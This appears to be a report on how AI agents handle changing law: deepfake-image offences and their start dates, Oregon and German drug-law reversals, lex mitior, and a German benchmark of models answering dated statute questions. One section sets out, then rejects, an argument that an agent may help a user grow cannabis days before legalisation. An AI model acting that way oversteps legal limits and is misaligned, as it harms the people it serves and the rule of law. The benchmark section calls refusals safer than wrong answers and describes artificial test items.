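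The second part of the Act requires platforms to give people a way to report intimate images, and to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request. A 2026 enforcement notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives 19 May 2026 as the deadline for setting up that process. The FTC handles breaches of the duty as a regulatory matter, and they are not crimes under the Act's new offences.

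### What an agent should answer on three dates

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | US: the President signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and its offences begin |
| 19 June 2025 | UK: the Act with the creation and request offences receives Royal Assent |
| 6 February 2026 | England and Wales: the creation and request offences begin |
| 29 April 2026 | UK: the Act with the offence on tools receives Royal Assent |
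| 19 May 2026 | US: the platforms' removal duty begins |
| 29 June 2026 | England and Wales: the offence on tools begins |

Suppose a user in London asks an agent whether it is legal to make a fake nude of an adult colleague who has not agreed to it. On 1 June 2025, before Parliament passed a bill to criminalise making such images, a correct agent would have answered that making the image was not in itself an offence, that sharing it without consent was, and that Parliament was considering the bill.

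On 1 December 2025, the agent should answer that Parliament has passed the new offence but no minister has brought it into force, so making the image is not yet a crime under that law. The agent should add that the user cannot rely on this answer in the new year, because the government could set a start date at a few weeks' notice.

By 1 March 2026, making the image is a crime. If the user then asks about a fake made in December 2025, the agent should give the earlier answer, because the offence does not cover acts before 6 February 2026. Prosecutors have up to three years to bring a case, so questions about images from early 2026 may still come up in 2029.

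The answers would be simpler for a user in the United States who wanted to publish the fake, because the federal offence took effect the day the President signed the bill. The platform duty took effect exactly a year later, on a deadline set in the Act itself. A model trained in the summer of 2025 could therefore apply the American duty correctly in June 2026, if the software around it supplied the date. It could not have known when the British offence would begin, because nobody had decided yet.

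Claude Fable 5's training cutoff is January 2026. Seven months of its training text would describe the British offence as a future one, and at most a few weeks of that text could mention the 6 February start date. If the verb-tense results of van Adrichem and colleagues carry over to statutes, the model might keep describing the offence as pending long after it took effect.

### Why the text of an Act is not enough

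Commencement regulations brought section 138 into force on 6 February 2026 without changing its wording. A search that finds the Act may not find those regulations. The official website gives the start date in a note below the section, but whether a model receives that note depends on how the legal database is designed. India's withheld hit-and-run clause raises the same difficulty.

The creation offence is cited as section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, but it was added to the Act later. A model that dates the offence by the Act's title could wrongly treat it as in force when someone made a fake in 2024.

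Start dates also differ between sections of the same Act. Ministers had already brought parts of the 2025 Act into force on five other dates before they started section 138, and sections 134 to 137 began on 20 August 2025. Under the commencement section of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, some provisions began the day the Act passed and others two months later, but most begin only when a minister decides. A section can also begin only in part. The official text lists section 98, on other intimate-image offences, as in force only "for specified purposes", so an agent would have to open the regulations to find out which purposes.

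Section 102 will let courts order offenders to delete intimate images, but it was also not in force in late August 2026. Its own transitional provision rules out an order for any offence committed before the section comes into force. A court sentencing someone in 2027 for a fake made in March 2026 could not make such an order, even if the section were in force by then.

Readers can just as easily mistake where an offence applies. The official website marks section 138 "U.K.", but the creation offence is part of the law of England and Wales. According to Bailie, as of late August 2026 the Scottish government had consulted on similar offences and Northern Ireland's justice minister planned to add them to a bill. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland start some provisions themselves, so one section can take effect on different days in different parts of the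 UK.

Announced dates can also move. The data protection changes that began on 5 February 2026 had been delayed from 19 December, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026). In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act itself to postpone its regulatory duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A model that had memorised the original dates would be wrong about both changes, even though those dates were correct when it learned them.

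### Too early and too late

People also get commencement dates wrong, and their mistakes end up in the pages that models learn from and search. On 30 April 2026, the day after the Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent, UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that platforms were "now legally required" to remove intimate images within 48 hours. That duty began two months later. An agent that relied on the article in May could have accused a website of breaching a duty that had not yet begun.

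A law firm made a subtler version of this mistake. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) states that the whole Act would take effect on 29 June 2026. Some provisions did begin automatically on that date, two months after passage, and regulations brought others into force the same day, including the offence on tools. But the power to order deletion did not begin then. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), from the law firm DWF, correctly states that "only certain provisions" came into force. An agent that found both pages would need the regulations, or the notes on the official website, to tell which firm was right.

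The opposite mistake is to treat a law already in force as still pending. Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences* records the Royal Assent of June 2025 and says the offence will start on a date the minister has yet to set. The entry was accurate at the time, but an agent that found it in March 2026 could conclude that making a fake was still legal. Official printed documents can also lag behind the law. TSO's *Daily List no. 126* (2026), a list of new government publications, shows that the regulations starting the offence on tools were printed on 1 July, two days after the offence began.

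A model is probably more likely to make the second mistake when most of its sources date from a law's passage. New Acts attract press releases and law firm briefings, while a commencement regulation may be a page long and get little attention. A model that learned mainly from headlines announcing that something "is now illegal" could make the first mistake instead. Neither tendency has been measured for these offences.

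The second mistake can lead an agent to help with a crime, but for intimate images the model provider's own policy may forbid such requests regardless of the law. An agent that followed such a policy would have refused to make the fake on all three dates, and its legal error would have affected only its explanation. Provider policies can't be counted on to prevent this harm, though, since in the Grok episode a widely available tool did produce such edits.

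An AI developer's usage policy gives much less protection where conduct is wrong only because the law forbids it. For example, an agent might handle complaints for a photo-sharing site under instructions to deal with each one within five days. That schedule was compatible with the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 18 May 2026, but from 19 May the Act required the site to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The developer's policy is unlikely to contain that deadline, so an agent with outdated legal knowledge would probably keep to the five days. In Britain, a company now commits a crime if it ignores certain orders about such images from the regulator Ofcom.

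## Drug possession in Oregon and Germany: repeal, re-enactment and leniency

Oregon changed possession of small amounts of drugs such as heroin from a crime to a civil violation in February 2021, then made it a crime again in September 2024. Germany legalised limited possession of cannabis in April 2024. When a legislature loosens a law and then tightens it again, three versions of the law may apply to a single act, and American and European courts use different rules to choose between them.

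### Oregon's return to a criminal penalty

Before Measure 110, possessing a personal-use amount of heroin, methamphetamine or LSD in Oregon was a misdemeanour. It was punishable by up to a year in jail and a $6,250 fine, according to *Decriminalizing drugs*, a report in the local newspaper Blue Mountain Eagle. In November 2020 about 58 percent of voters approved the measure, which made possession of a small amount (less than one gram, for heroin) a "Class E violation" with a $100 fine. Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Ballot Measure 110* (2021) says people could avoid the fine by completing a health assessment at a recovery centre or through a state phone line.

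Under the reform, popularly called "decriminalisation", possessing large amounts remained a crime, though it was reduced from a felony to a misdemeanour with up to 364 days in jail. The reform did not reduce commercial drug offences. Legislators amended the measure the following year and described its purpose in *Oregon Laws 2021* (Oregon Legislature, 2021) as "removing criminal penalties for low-level drug possession".

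In 2024, Oregon lawmakers restored a criminal penalty for drug possession, three years after Measure 110 had removed it. Campaigners were threatening to put a rollback of the measure on the November ballot, and lawmakers wanted to pass their own plan first, according to KGW, a Portland television station. The state Senate approved House Bill 4002 by 21 votes to 8, Courthouse News reported, and the governor signed it on 1 April. The penalty took effect on 1 September, so possession remained only a violation for five months after the signing.

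The new offence is milder than the one Oregon had before 2021. KGW's report describes an initial 18 months of probation, with up to 30 days in jail for breaking the terms and up to six months for a more serious breach. The law also allows counties to set up "deflection" programmes, which send people to treatment instead of court, but OPB's *Oregon governor signs bill criminalizing drug possession* (2024) notes that counties don't have to do so. To say what is likely to happen to someone caught with half a gram of heroin, an agent therefore needs to know the county as well as the date.

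Possession of these drugs remained a federal crime throughout these changes, punishable under the Controlled Substances Act by up to a year in prison for a first offence. In 2022, the correct answer to "Is it a crime to possess heroin in Portland?" was no under Oregon law and yes under federal law. An agent asked to help someone obtain drugs should have refused at every point, because of the federal ban and because selling drugs was still a state crime.

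Oregon's changes matter more to an agent that judges what people have already done. For example, a landlord might use an agent to check whether tenants have broken a lease term that forbids crimes under Oregon law. A tenant caught with half a gram of heroin in June 2022 had not broken that term, but one caught with the same amount in October 2024 had.

Oregon Legislature's *Measure 110*, an official explanation of the reform, misprints the date when the lower penalties began as 1 February 2020 instead of 1 February 2021. An agent that copied the date would wrongly treat possession in the summer of 2020 as a civil violation. It could catch the misprint by checking the date against that of the vote, which took place nine months later.

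### What models with different cutoffs would believe

A model's answer about Oregon depends on where its training cutoff falls in this sequence. The table shows what three models would probably have learned and how accurately they would answer two questions about state law if they relied on that knowledge.

| Training cutoff | What the model would believe | Possession in June 2022 | Possession in October 2024 |
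|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | A crime, with up to a year in jail | Wrong, because it was a violation | Right that it was a crime, wrong about the sentence |
| Mid-2022 | A violation, with a $100 fine | Right | Wrong, because it was a crime again |
| Mid-2025 | A crime again, with up to six months in jail | Right only if it uses the earlier law | Right |

On the October 2024 question, the model from 2020 does better than the one from 2022, but only by luck. Oregon had repealed the offence that the 2020 model describes and created a different one. Testers who asked only whether possession was a crime would give that model full marks. They would also need to ask for the maximum sentence to discover that its knowledge was out of date.

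The 2022 model's mistake is more dangerous because it would treat a crime as a minor violation. Its training data would also give no sign of the error, since it would contain an official text, a start date that had passed and many reports of the law in operation. Unlike reports of a bill still in parliament, these would give little reason to expect another change.

A model trained up to 2025 could still get Oregon's law wrong, even though its training data would cover all three stages. The data would include articles from 2021 to 2023 that describe Oregon as having decriminalised drugs, as well as later ones about the reversal. The model could repeat the older description, or apply the 2024 offence to someone caught with drugs in 2022. Nobody appears to have measured how often models make either mistake about Oregon.

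### What Germany legalised

*Legalisierung von Cannabis* (Weyermann, 2024) explains that before April 2024, German law listed cannabis as a narcotic that nobody could lawfully trade, and almost any dealing with it, including possession, was an offence. The Consumer Cannabis Act, the main part of the reform, still contains a general prohibition in section 2(1), followed by exceptions for adults in section 2(3), according to *Zwischen Teil-Entkriminalisierung und Rufen nach Re-Regulierung* (Giannini, 2025). An adult may carry up to 25 grams in public and keep up to 50 grams at home.

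The local police leaflet *Konsumcannabisgesetz (KCanG)* (Polizei Warendorf, 2024) adds that adults may keep up to three living plants at home. They may not use cannabis in the presence of anyone under 18, or within 100 metres of a school or public sports ground. A model that retrieved only section 2(1) would report that cannabis was still banned, and one that relied on headlines about legalisation would miss the limits.

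In Germany, possessing slightly more cannabis than the law allows is an administrative offence rather than a crime. Bavaria's schedule of fines, Gesetze Bayern's *Einzelne Ordnungswidrigkeiten*, sets a fine of 500 to 1,000 euros for carrying more than 25 and up to 30 grams. It has a separate entry for possessing more than 50 and up to 60 grams in total. In Munich, then, carrying 24 grams is lawful, carrying 28 grams risks a fine, and carrying 35 grams is a crime. The limits refer to dried weight, so a photograph of a freshly cut plant on a scale would not show whether the amount is lawful.

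The reform also covered people already convicted. Its text, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zum Umgang mit Konsumcannabis* (2024), amends the introductory act to the Criminal Code and the law on the federal register of convictions. Unserved sentences lapsed if the new law no longer penalised the conduct. The contents page of LexMea's *Konsumcannabisgesetz* lists "Rehabilitierungsmaßnahmen" (rehabilitation measures) in the Act's chapter on penalties. Under these measures, people can apply to have some old cannabis convictions deleted from the register.

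An agent that screens job applicants could make a mistake here even with accurate information about the law in 2022. A conviction from that year may have been correct at the time but later removed from the register. If the agent relied on an old copy of the record, it would penalize the applicant for a conviction that the state had agreed to delete.

Germany may reverse course as Oregon did. Giannini's September 2025 article also covers calls to tighten the rules again. If parliament tightened them, a court dealing with an offence from early 2024 could have three versions of the law to choose from.

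### The European and international rules on milder laws

Article 15(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, covers both harsher and milder changes in the law. It begins with the rule of non-retroactivity and ends with lex mitior, the rule that if the law later provides for a lighter penalty, "the offender shall benefit thereby" (*ICCPR Article 15 (1)*, ECCC, Cambodia's war crimes tribunal). Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar sentence on lighter penalties, which binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law.

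Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights has no such provision. In 1978 the body that then screened complaints under the Convention concluded that Article 7 gave offenders no right to benefit from a later, milder law. The European Court of Human Rights abandoned that view in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009), a case involving three successive penalties.

Franco Scoppola killed his wife and injured one of his sons in September 1999. At the time, the maximum penalty was life imprisonment with daytime isolation. In January 2000 a new Italian law allowed defendants in his position to choose a simplified trial, and replaced the life sentence with thirty years for those who did. Scoppola chose the simplified trial, and on 24 November 2000 a judge in Rome sentenced him to thirty years. On the same day, the government issued a decree under which defendants like him would get life imprisonment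 without isolation instead of thirty years. An appeal court applied the decree and gave him a life sentence.

The Court held that Scoppola was entitled to the thirty-year penalty, even though it was not in force on the day of the crime or at the end of the case. It ruled that if the law changes between the offence and the final judgment, courts must apply "the law whose provisions are most favourable to the defendant". It pointed to a growing consensus for this principle in Europe and elsewhere, and reasoned that a court should not impose a penalty the state now considers excessive merely because it applied at the time of the offence. Italy's highest criminal court replaced the life sentence with thirty years in February 2010, according to the Committee of Ministers' *Scoppola against Italy* (2011), a record of how Italy complied.

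German law states the rule in section 2 of its *Criminal Code* (1998). Under subsection 1, the law in force at the time of the act applies by default. If that law changes before judgment, subsection 3 requires the court to apply "the most lenient law". Someone caught carrying 20 grams of cannabis in March 2024 and tried in May would therefore benefit from the new Act. Subsection 3 would not help a person whose conviction had become final in February, so parliament had to write separate provisions for such cases.

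Under the code, an offence is committed when the offender acts, regardless of when the result occurs. If someone sends a destructive computer program in March and it wipes a company's files in May, the starting point is the law in force in March. If the law changes while the offence is still going on, the starting point is the law in force when the act is completed.

Section 2(4) makes an exception for temporary laws, which generally still apply to acts committed while they were in force. If a city banned drones for the week of a summit, trials would nearly always come after the ban had ended, so without the exception almost nobody could be punished for breaking it. Italy's code has a similar exception for "exceptional and temporary" laws.

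A Danish case applied similar reasoning to a ban that the government had lifted. Denmark had forbidden its residents to enter certain conflict zones, including the Raqqa area of Syria, without permission. A man went there to fight Islamic State alongside a Kurdish militia, and Denmark's Supreme Court sentenced him to six months in prison, as Højesteret's *Violation of entry and residence ban* (2020) reports. The ban on that area had been lifted by the time his case was decided. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Mørck Jensen v. Denmark* (2022), found no violation, because the government had lifted the ban when conditions in the zone changed, a change that had no bearing on his guilt.

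An agent therefore has to find out why a prohibition ended as well as when. Germany legalised some cannabis possession because parliament changed its view of the conduct, whereas Denmark lifted its entry ban because the situation in Syria had changed. The reason may not appear in the text of the repeal, so the agent might have to look in parliamentary papers or government statements.

### The American rule

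The United States Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws, which it calls "ex post facto" laws, in one clause that binds Congress and another that binds the states. Neither clause requires courts to give a defendant the benefit of a later, milder law. A legislature may grant that benefit, but unless it does, the earlier, harsher law applies by default under federal law.

That assumption is in the federal savings statute, *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (1 U.S.C. § 109, 2024). Repealing a statute does not extinguish any penalty already incurred under it "unless the repealing Act shall so expressly provide", and the old statute remains in force for prosecutions. The same section preserves liability under temporary statutes after they expire. The American rule for every repealed statute therefore resembles the German exception for temporary ones, and India's savings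 clause works in much the same way.

The United States made this difference explicit when it ratified the Covenant in 1992. It declined to be bound by the sentence on lighter penalties in Article 15 because American courts generally apply the penalty in force when the offence took place. A model that has learned that Article 15 guarantees leniency and that the United States is a party to the Covenant could easily give the wrong answer about which penalty applies to an American defendant.

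The word "expressly" is also less strict than it looks. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court applied a 2010 reduction in crack cocaine penalties to people who had offended before the reduction but were sentenced after it, although Congress had not plainly said that it should. The justices inferred from the law's wording and purpose that Congress intended this. An agent that does not find the word "retroactive" in a repealing Act therefore cannot yet be sure that the old penalty still applies.

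### Lex mitior as a procedure

In a country that follows *Scoppola*, working out which law applies takes several steps:

1. Establish the date of the act and whether the judgment is final.
2. List every version of the law in force at any time between the act and the final judgment, including periods when the conduct was not a crime.
3. Remove any change that does not count, such as the expiry of a temporary law.
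4. Apply each remaining version to the facts of the case.
5. Choose the version with the mildest result for the accused.

Suppose L₁ to Lₙ are the versions of the law in order of date, starting with the one in force at the time of the act, and P(L, F) is the penalty under version L for the facts F. The penalty is zero if that version does not make the conduct an offence. Under the leniency rule, the outcome is the smallest of P(L₁, F), …, P(Lₙ, F). A rule based only on the date of the act gives P(L₁, F), even if the law changed later.

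The comparison is harder than the formula suggests, because a penalty is usually a range. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the Convention* (2024) describes a Bosnian case in which the sentence fell within the ranges of both an old and a new code. The Court still found a violation, because one code had a lower minimum and the defendant might have received a shorter sentence under it. An agent that compared only maximum sentences would have missed this difference.

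The comparison must also use the facts of the case. Measure 110 reduced the penalty for possessing half a gram of heroin to a $100 fine, but possessing one gram or more remained a crime punishable by up to 364 days in jail. Which version is mildest, and by how much, may depend on the quantity, so an agent could not properly rank Oregon's three drug laws from harsh to mild without knowing what the person had been carrying.

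Some versions of a law don't count because they never applied to the accused. In *Cesarano v. Italy* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man on trial for murders from 1983. In 2000 he could have chosen the same simplified trial as Scoppola, with its thirty-year limit, but he did not ask for it until 2012, after the limit had been removed. The Court held that the penalties for that kind of trial counted only from the date of his request, so he kept his life sentence. An agent given only the text and dates of each law would have listed the thirty-year penalty and chosen it.

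Accidental gaps in the law may not count either. Ukraine abolished the death penalty about three months before replacing it with life imprisonment, and a prisoner argued that he was entitled to the fifteen-year maximum sentence that remained in between. He lost, according to the Court's guide, partly because the gap was unintentional. By dates alone, the version of the law with the fifteen-year maximum would count as in force like any other.

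Conduct that continues across a change in the law has to be considered separately. In a Czech case about a man who repeatedly abused someone he lived with, the Court let the national courts treat all the abuse as one offence under the law in force when it ended. The Court allowed this because the earlier acts were already crimes when he committed them, and the sentence was no harsher than if the national courts had judged the acts before and after the change separately.

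### An act in January 2021

A hypothetical European country has the same three drug laws as Oregon, starting on the same dates. On 20 January 2021 police find half a gram of heroin on a musician, who then goes abroad. The musician is tried after returning, and the judgment becomes final in March 2025.

The list has three versions of the law. Under the law in force in January 2021, the musician faces up to 364 days in jail and a $6,250 fine. Under the law that took effect twelve days later, the maximum penalty is a $100 fine for a civil violation. Under the law in force at the trial, possession is a crime with up to six months in jail. The result depends heavily on how one chooses between them.

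| Rule the agent uses | Law it selects | Most severe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lex mitior | February 2021 | $100 fine, no crime |
| Law on the date of the act | Before February 2021 | 364 days in jail and a $6,250 fine |
| Law on the date of judgment | September 2024 | Six months in jail |
| Milder of the laws at the act and at judgment | September 2024 | Six months in jail |

The case in the last row is the easiest to get wrong. An agent that compared only the law at the time of the act with today's law would find today's milder and apply it as the lex mitior, overlooking the law that was in force for three and a half years in between. A date filter, a retrieval step that discards every version not in force on one chosen date, has the same weakness, because filtering by the date of the act or the date of judgment would discard the version that decides the case.

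A court in the real Oregon would probably start from the 364-day maximum, because the state's criminal code has its own savings provision, which keeps an amended or repealed offence in force for people who violated it before the change. The musician's position would then depend on whether Measure 110 made an exception for old cases and whether prosecutors still had time to bring a charge. An agent that knew all three penalties would still give the wrong answer if it applied European retroactivity rules in Oregon.

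If the musician had carried the heroin in June 2022, both approaches would lead to the $100 fine, because it was the penalty on the date of the act and also the mildest on the list. An agent that applied the law on the date of judgment would wrongly treat a civil violation as a crime.

### Acting before an expected repeal

Lex mitior could give an AI agent a reason to break a law that is about to end. Suppose that on 25 March 2024, after parliament had approved the Cannabis Act, a man in Munich asked the AI agent running his indoor garden to start three cannabis plants. Growing them was still an offence but would become lawful a week later. Any trial would almost certainly be held after 1 April, and section 2(3) of the Criminal Code would then require the court to apply the milder law. The agent could therefore be fairly confident that nobody would be punished.

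A defender of planting them that day could argue that an agent should consider only expected liability, meaning the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes took a similar view in 1897, when he argued that law consists of predictions about what courts will do. If courts will acquit, it seems odd to insist that the act is illegal. And since parliament has already decided that three plants at home do not deserve punishment, a refusal protects nobody and only makes the agent less useful.

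The usual practical answer is that predictions about repeals can fail. A government may postpone the start date, or the case may become final before the new law begins. In the United States, a savings statute would normally preserve liability even if the repeal went ahead as planned. Someone who carried heroin in Oregon in January 2021, confident because voters had already approved Measure 110, could have made the mistake of relying on a coming repeal. These are good reasons for caution, but they do not refute the argument, because they only raise the expected liability. A defender could reply that the agent should act whenever the repeal is certain enough.

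Lex mitior is better understood as changing the consequences of an offence without making the act lawful on the day it was committed. The Covenant gives the benefit of a lighter penalty to "the offender", a word that would make no sense if the later law meant there had never been an offence. German law has the same structure. Under section 2(1), the starting point is the law at the time of the act, and section 2(3) then allows a later change to soften the result. On 25 March the police could still have seized the plants and opened an investigation.

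The Italian government raised a related point in *Scoppola*, arguing that people should not be able to decide whether to commit an offence "with an eye to what might happen subsequently". The Court ruled against Italy but did not endorse that kind of calculation. It was deciding which penalty a judge must impose on someone who has already committed a crime. Scoppola could not have planned around the thirty-year limit, which did not exist when he killed his wife.

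The start date is also part of what parliament decided. Legislators could have made home growing lawful at once, but they chose 1 April. An agent that planted in March because parliament no longer objected to the plants would be ignoring the date it chose. The same reasoning applies to laws that create offences. Between April and September 2024, Oregon had enacted a new possession offence that had not yet taken effect. An agent that treated approved changes as already in force would have called possession a state crime during those months, when it was still a violation.

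Expected liability is also a poor guide for an AI agent in particular. An agent cannot go to prison, so it can weigh only the liability of the person it works for, which falls whenever the police are unlikely to find out. An agent that reasoned this way would be close to the AI henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues describe. Counting only lawful sources of leniency, such as repeals, would exclude the chance of escaping detection, but it would still let the agent rely on pardons, and O'Keefe and colleagues reject that reliance.

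The opposing view is strongest when the authorities have openly stopped enforcing a law and its repeal is a formality. According to the Court's guide, long toleration of some conduct may in certain circumstances amount to decriminalisation in practice, but a defendant cannot escape liability merely because prosecutors left other people alone. An agent might reasonably give weight to a formal, public policy of non-enforcement, but a forecast of repeal is weaker evidence.

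In the Munich case, refusing does little harm. The agent can explain that growing the plants is an offence until 1 April and offer to start them then. Refusing would do more harm if the change in the law were two years away, but the repeal would then also be less certain.

Forecasting a repeal is appropriate when the act has already happened. If police had found the three plants on 20 March, an agent helping the man's lawyer should have pointed out that the law would change on 1 April, and that the man would benefit only if the judgment was not yet final by then. The lawyer might then have advised him to appeal instead of accepting a conviction in the last week of March.

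## German statute questions answered from memory, by web search and from dated texts

There are no such tests for India's penal code or Oregon's drug laws, and the closest large measurement of outdated answers concerns German statutes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) compares models answering from memory, with web search, and from texts that software had selected by date. It covers six statutes: the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure, the Commercial Code, the Fiscal Code, the Income Tax Act and the Federal Building Code. It does not cover the Criminal Code, so its results apply directly to the powers of police and courts but only by analogy to what counts as a crime.

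### How the researchers built the questions

A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the questions and the reference answers. For the simpler questions, software picked a provision at random and gave the model two successive versions of it. If the model classified the change as substantive, such as a change to a deadline, an amount or a right, it wrote a case dated so that only one version applied. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked all 697 results and kept 312. They rejected, for example, questions that had the same answer under both versions and reference answers that contained legal errors. More than half of the results failed, which suggests that legal tests written by a model are unreliable unless a lawyer checks them.

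In 115 of the remaining questions, the law changed after 1 November 2024, the cutoff the researchers used for this part of the test. One concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The Civil Code required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email is now enough. A model that applied the old rule would wrongly answer that the objection was invalid.

Another 113 questions need an older version of a single provision, and 84 combine several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one of the 84, an auditor's careless work in March 2020 costs a company 1.2 million euros. At the time, the Commercial Code capped the auditor's liability at 1 million euros. The cap has since risen to 1.5 million, so a model that applied current law would award the company too much.

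Because each case has a date, later amendments should rarely make the answer key wrong. Answers to undated questions easily go out of date. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked the answer keys of tests on fast-changing general facts and found that 76 percent of the errors were answers that had changed since they were written.

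### Selecting the law by date

One question on criminal procedure describes a traffic stop on 3 March 2017. The driver smells strongly of alcohol and slurs his speech. A police officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty, because he believes he can decide this himself in traffic cases. The question is whether the order was lawful.

Section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure then required a judge's order unless waiting would have endangered the evidence. A judge was available, so the officer's order was unlawful. A new version, in force since 24 August 2017, lets the police order the sample themselves when they suspect drink-driving. A model that applied this version would wrongly answer that the officer's order was lawful.

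The researchers' software finds the right version in five steps:

1. **Extract the date of the facts.** A pattern-matching rule finds "3 March 2017" in the question.
2. **Identify the statute.** The language model picks the Code of Criminal Procedure. The question also names section 316 of the Criminal Code, the drink-driving offence, so the model has to recognise that the dispute is about police powers.
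3. **Discard versions not in force.** If a version was valid from day *s* to day *e*, the date filter keeps it only if *s* ≤ *d* ≤ *e*, where *d* is the date of the facts. For the new section 81a, *s* is 24 August 2017, so the filter removes it.
4. **Fetch the relevant provisions.** The old section 81a should be among them.
5. **Answer the question.** The model receives the full text of those provisions and applies them to the case.

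The researchers tried two methods for the fourth step. In the first, software turns the question and each passage of the remaining law into lists of numbers, **q** and **p**, that represent their meaning. It ranks the passages by their similarity to the question, measured as the cosine of the angle between the lists, **q**·**p** / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖), and retrieves the provisions that contain the six closest passages. In the second, the model reads the statute's table of contents and chooses which provisions to retrieve.

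Text similarity cannot replace the date filter. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) point out in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* that successive versions of a provision often differ by a single number, so a search based on meaning treats them as almost identical. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some of their questions, accuracy fell substantially.

The filter depends on finding the correct date, which the test makes easy by stating dates in full. A real user might write "last spring" or give no date. A case can also contain several dates. The tenant in the earlier example received the notice on 10 February and objected on 20 February. If the law had changed in between, the software would have had to use the date of the objection. An agent deciding whether to act has an easier task, because it needs only today's date.

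Knowing the date of the facts does not always settle which version of a statute a court will apply. Putzke and Putzke, in *Geltung des Rückwirkungsverbots bei Verfahrensverstößen*, discuss a case about section 81a. In December 2016 police took blood from a woman who had been driving a truck, without a judge's order. By the time the Higher Regional Court in Rostock heard her appeal in November 2017, the new version of the section was in force. The court applied it to the pending case and allowed the result as evidence, without deciding whether the police had broken the old rule.

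Putzke and Putzke agree with the Rostock court because non-retroactivity protects people from new offences and penalties but not from new rules of procedure. They also report the opposing view that the legislature must authorise a forcible measure before the police carry it out. Other German courts have sided with Rostock, according to IWW's *Wegfall des Richtervorbehalts*, a note for traffic lawyers.

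The test covers only whether the officer's order was lawful, so its answer is right. But if the driver's lawyer asked an agent in late 2017 whether the trial court could use the blood result, the agent would need the new version, which a filter set to 3 March would have discarded. The filter has the same weakness under lex mitior.

### Results for changes after the training cutoff

The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 the 115 questions about recent changes. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compared each answer with the reference answer and gave it marks from 0 to 1 for the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version applied. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks.

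| Model | Source of the law | Outcome | Reasoning | Version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Memory | 40.0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Web search | 47.0 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Dated texts, by similarity | 83.5 | 49.6 | 74.8 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Dated texts, by table of contents | 83.5 | 46.1 | 73.0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Memory | 24.4 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 22 |
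| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63.5 | 17.4 | 55.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Dated texts, by similarity | 87.0 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Dated texts, by table of contents | 83.5 | 49.6 | 71.3 | 2 |

ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40 percent from memory overstates its knowledge. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so guessing would get about half of those right. The model did worse than that, probably because it kept applying the old rule, and the researchers had deliberately chosen cases where the old rule gives the wrong result. None of its answers had fully correct reasoning. It reached the right outcome in 46 cases but fully identified the right version in only 16, so at least 30 of its correct outcomes had a faulty legal basis.

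Refusals also affect the comparison. Each model had instructions to reply with a fixed sentence if it lacked enough information. When answering from memory, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. Claude was right on about 30 percent of the 93 questions it answered. Its refusals were safer than wrong answers because they can prompt a search.

However, the refusal counts do not cleanly measure caution, because the instructions also told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, and the models received none in the memory setting. A model that followed those instructions strictly would have declined all 115 questions.

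Web search raised the share of answers with the right version of the statute from 5 to 56 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only from 14 to 17 percent for ChatGPT-5.1. Search was optional for both models, so ChatGPT may have searched less often because of high confidence in its answers from memory. It may also have searched but used the results badly.

Both models reached the right outcome at least 83 percent of the time with dated texts, and the two ways of fetching provisions did not differ significantly. Only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning, but many of the others came close, with average marks on the four criteria ranging from 0.78 to 0.88. Access to the right text affected the results far more than the choice between these two models.

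To check the AI judge, a legal expert separately marked 192 answers. The two sets of marks correlated at 0.85. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree, was 0.86 for outcomes but only 0.55 for the provisions cited. Agreement was also lower for answers from memory and web search than for those from dated texts. The judge's errors could obscure small differences between methods but are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points in outcomes between web search and dated texts.

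Cymbler and colleagues object to any use of AI judges in this field. They argue that an AI judge can accept an answer from the wrong year because it matches the judge's training data. In the German test, the judge had an expert-checked reference answer for comparison, which should reduce that risk.

### Older law and the weakness of web search

For the questions about older law, the researchers used ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. The correct versions mostly predate these models' training, so a wrong answer may reflect newer-law bias, the tendency to apply the latest version of a law to earlier events, rather than the law being missing from the training data. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) examines this bias in Chinese civil cases. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes.

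| Model | Provisions needed | Memory | Web search | Dated texts, by similarity | Dated texts, by table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Several | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
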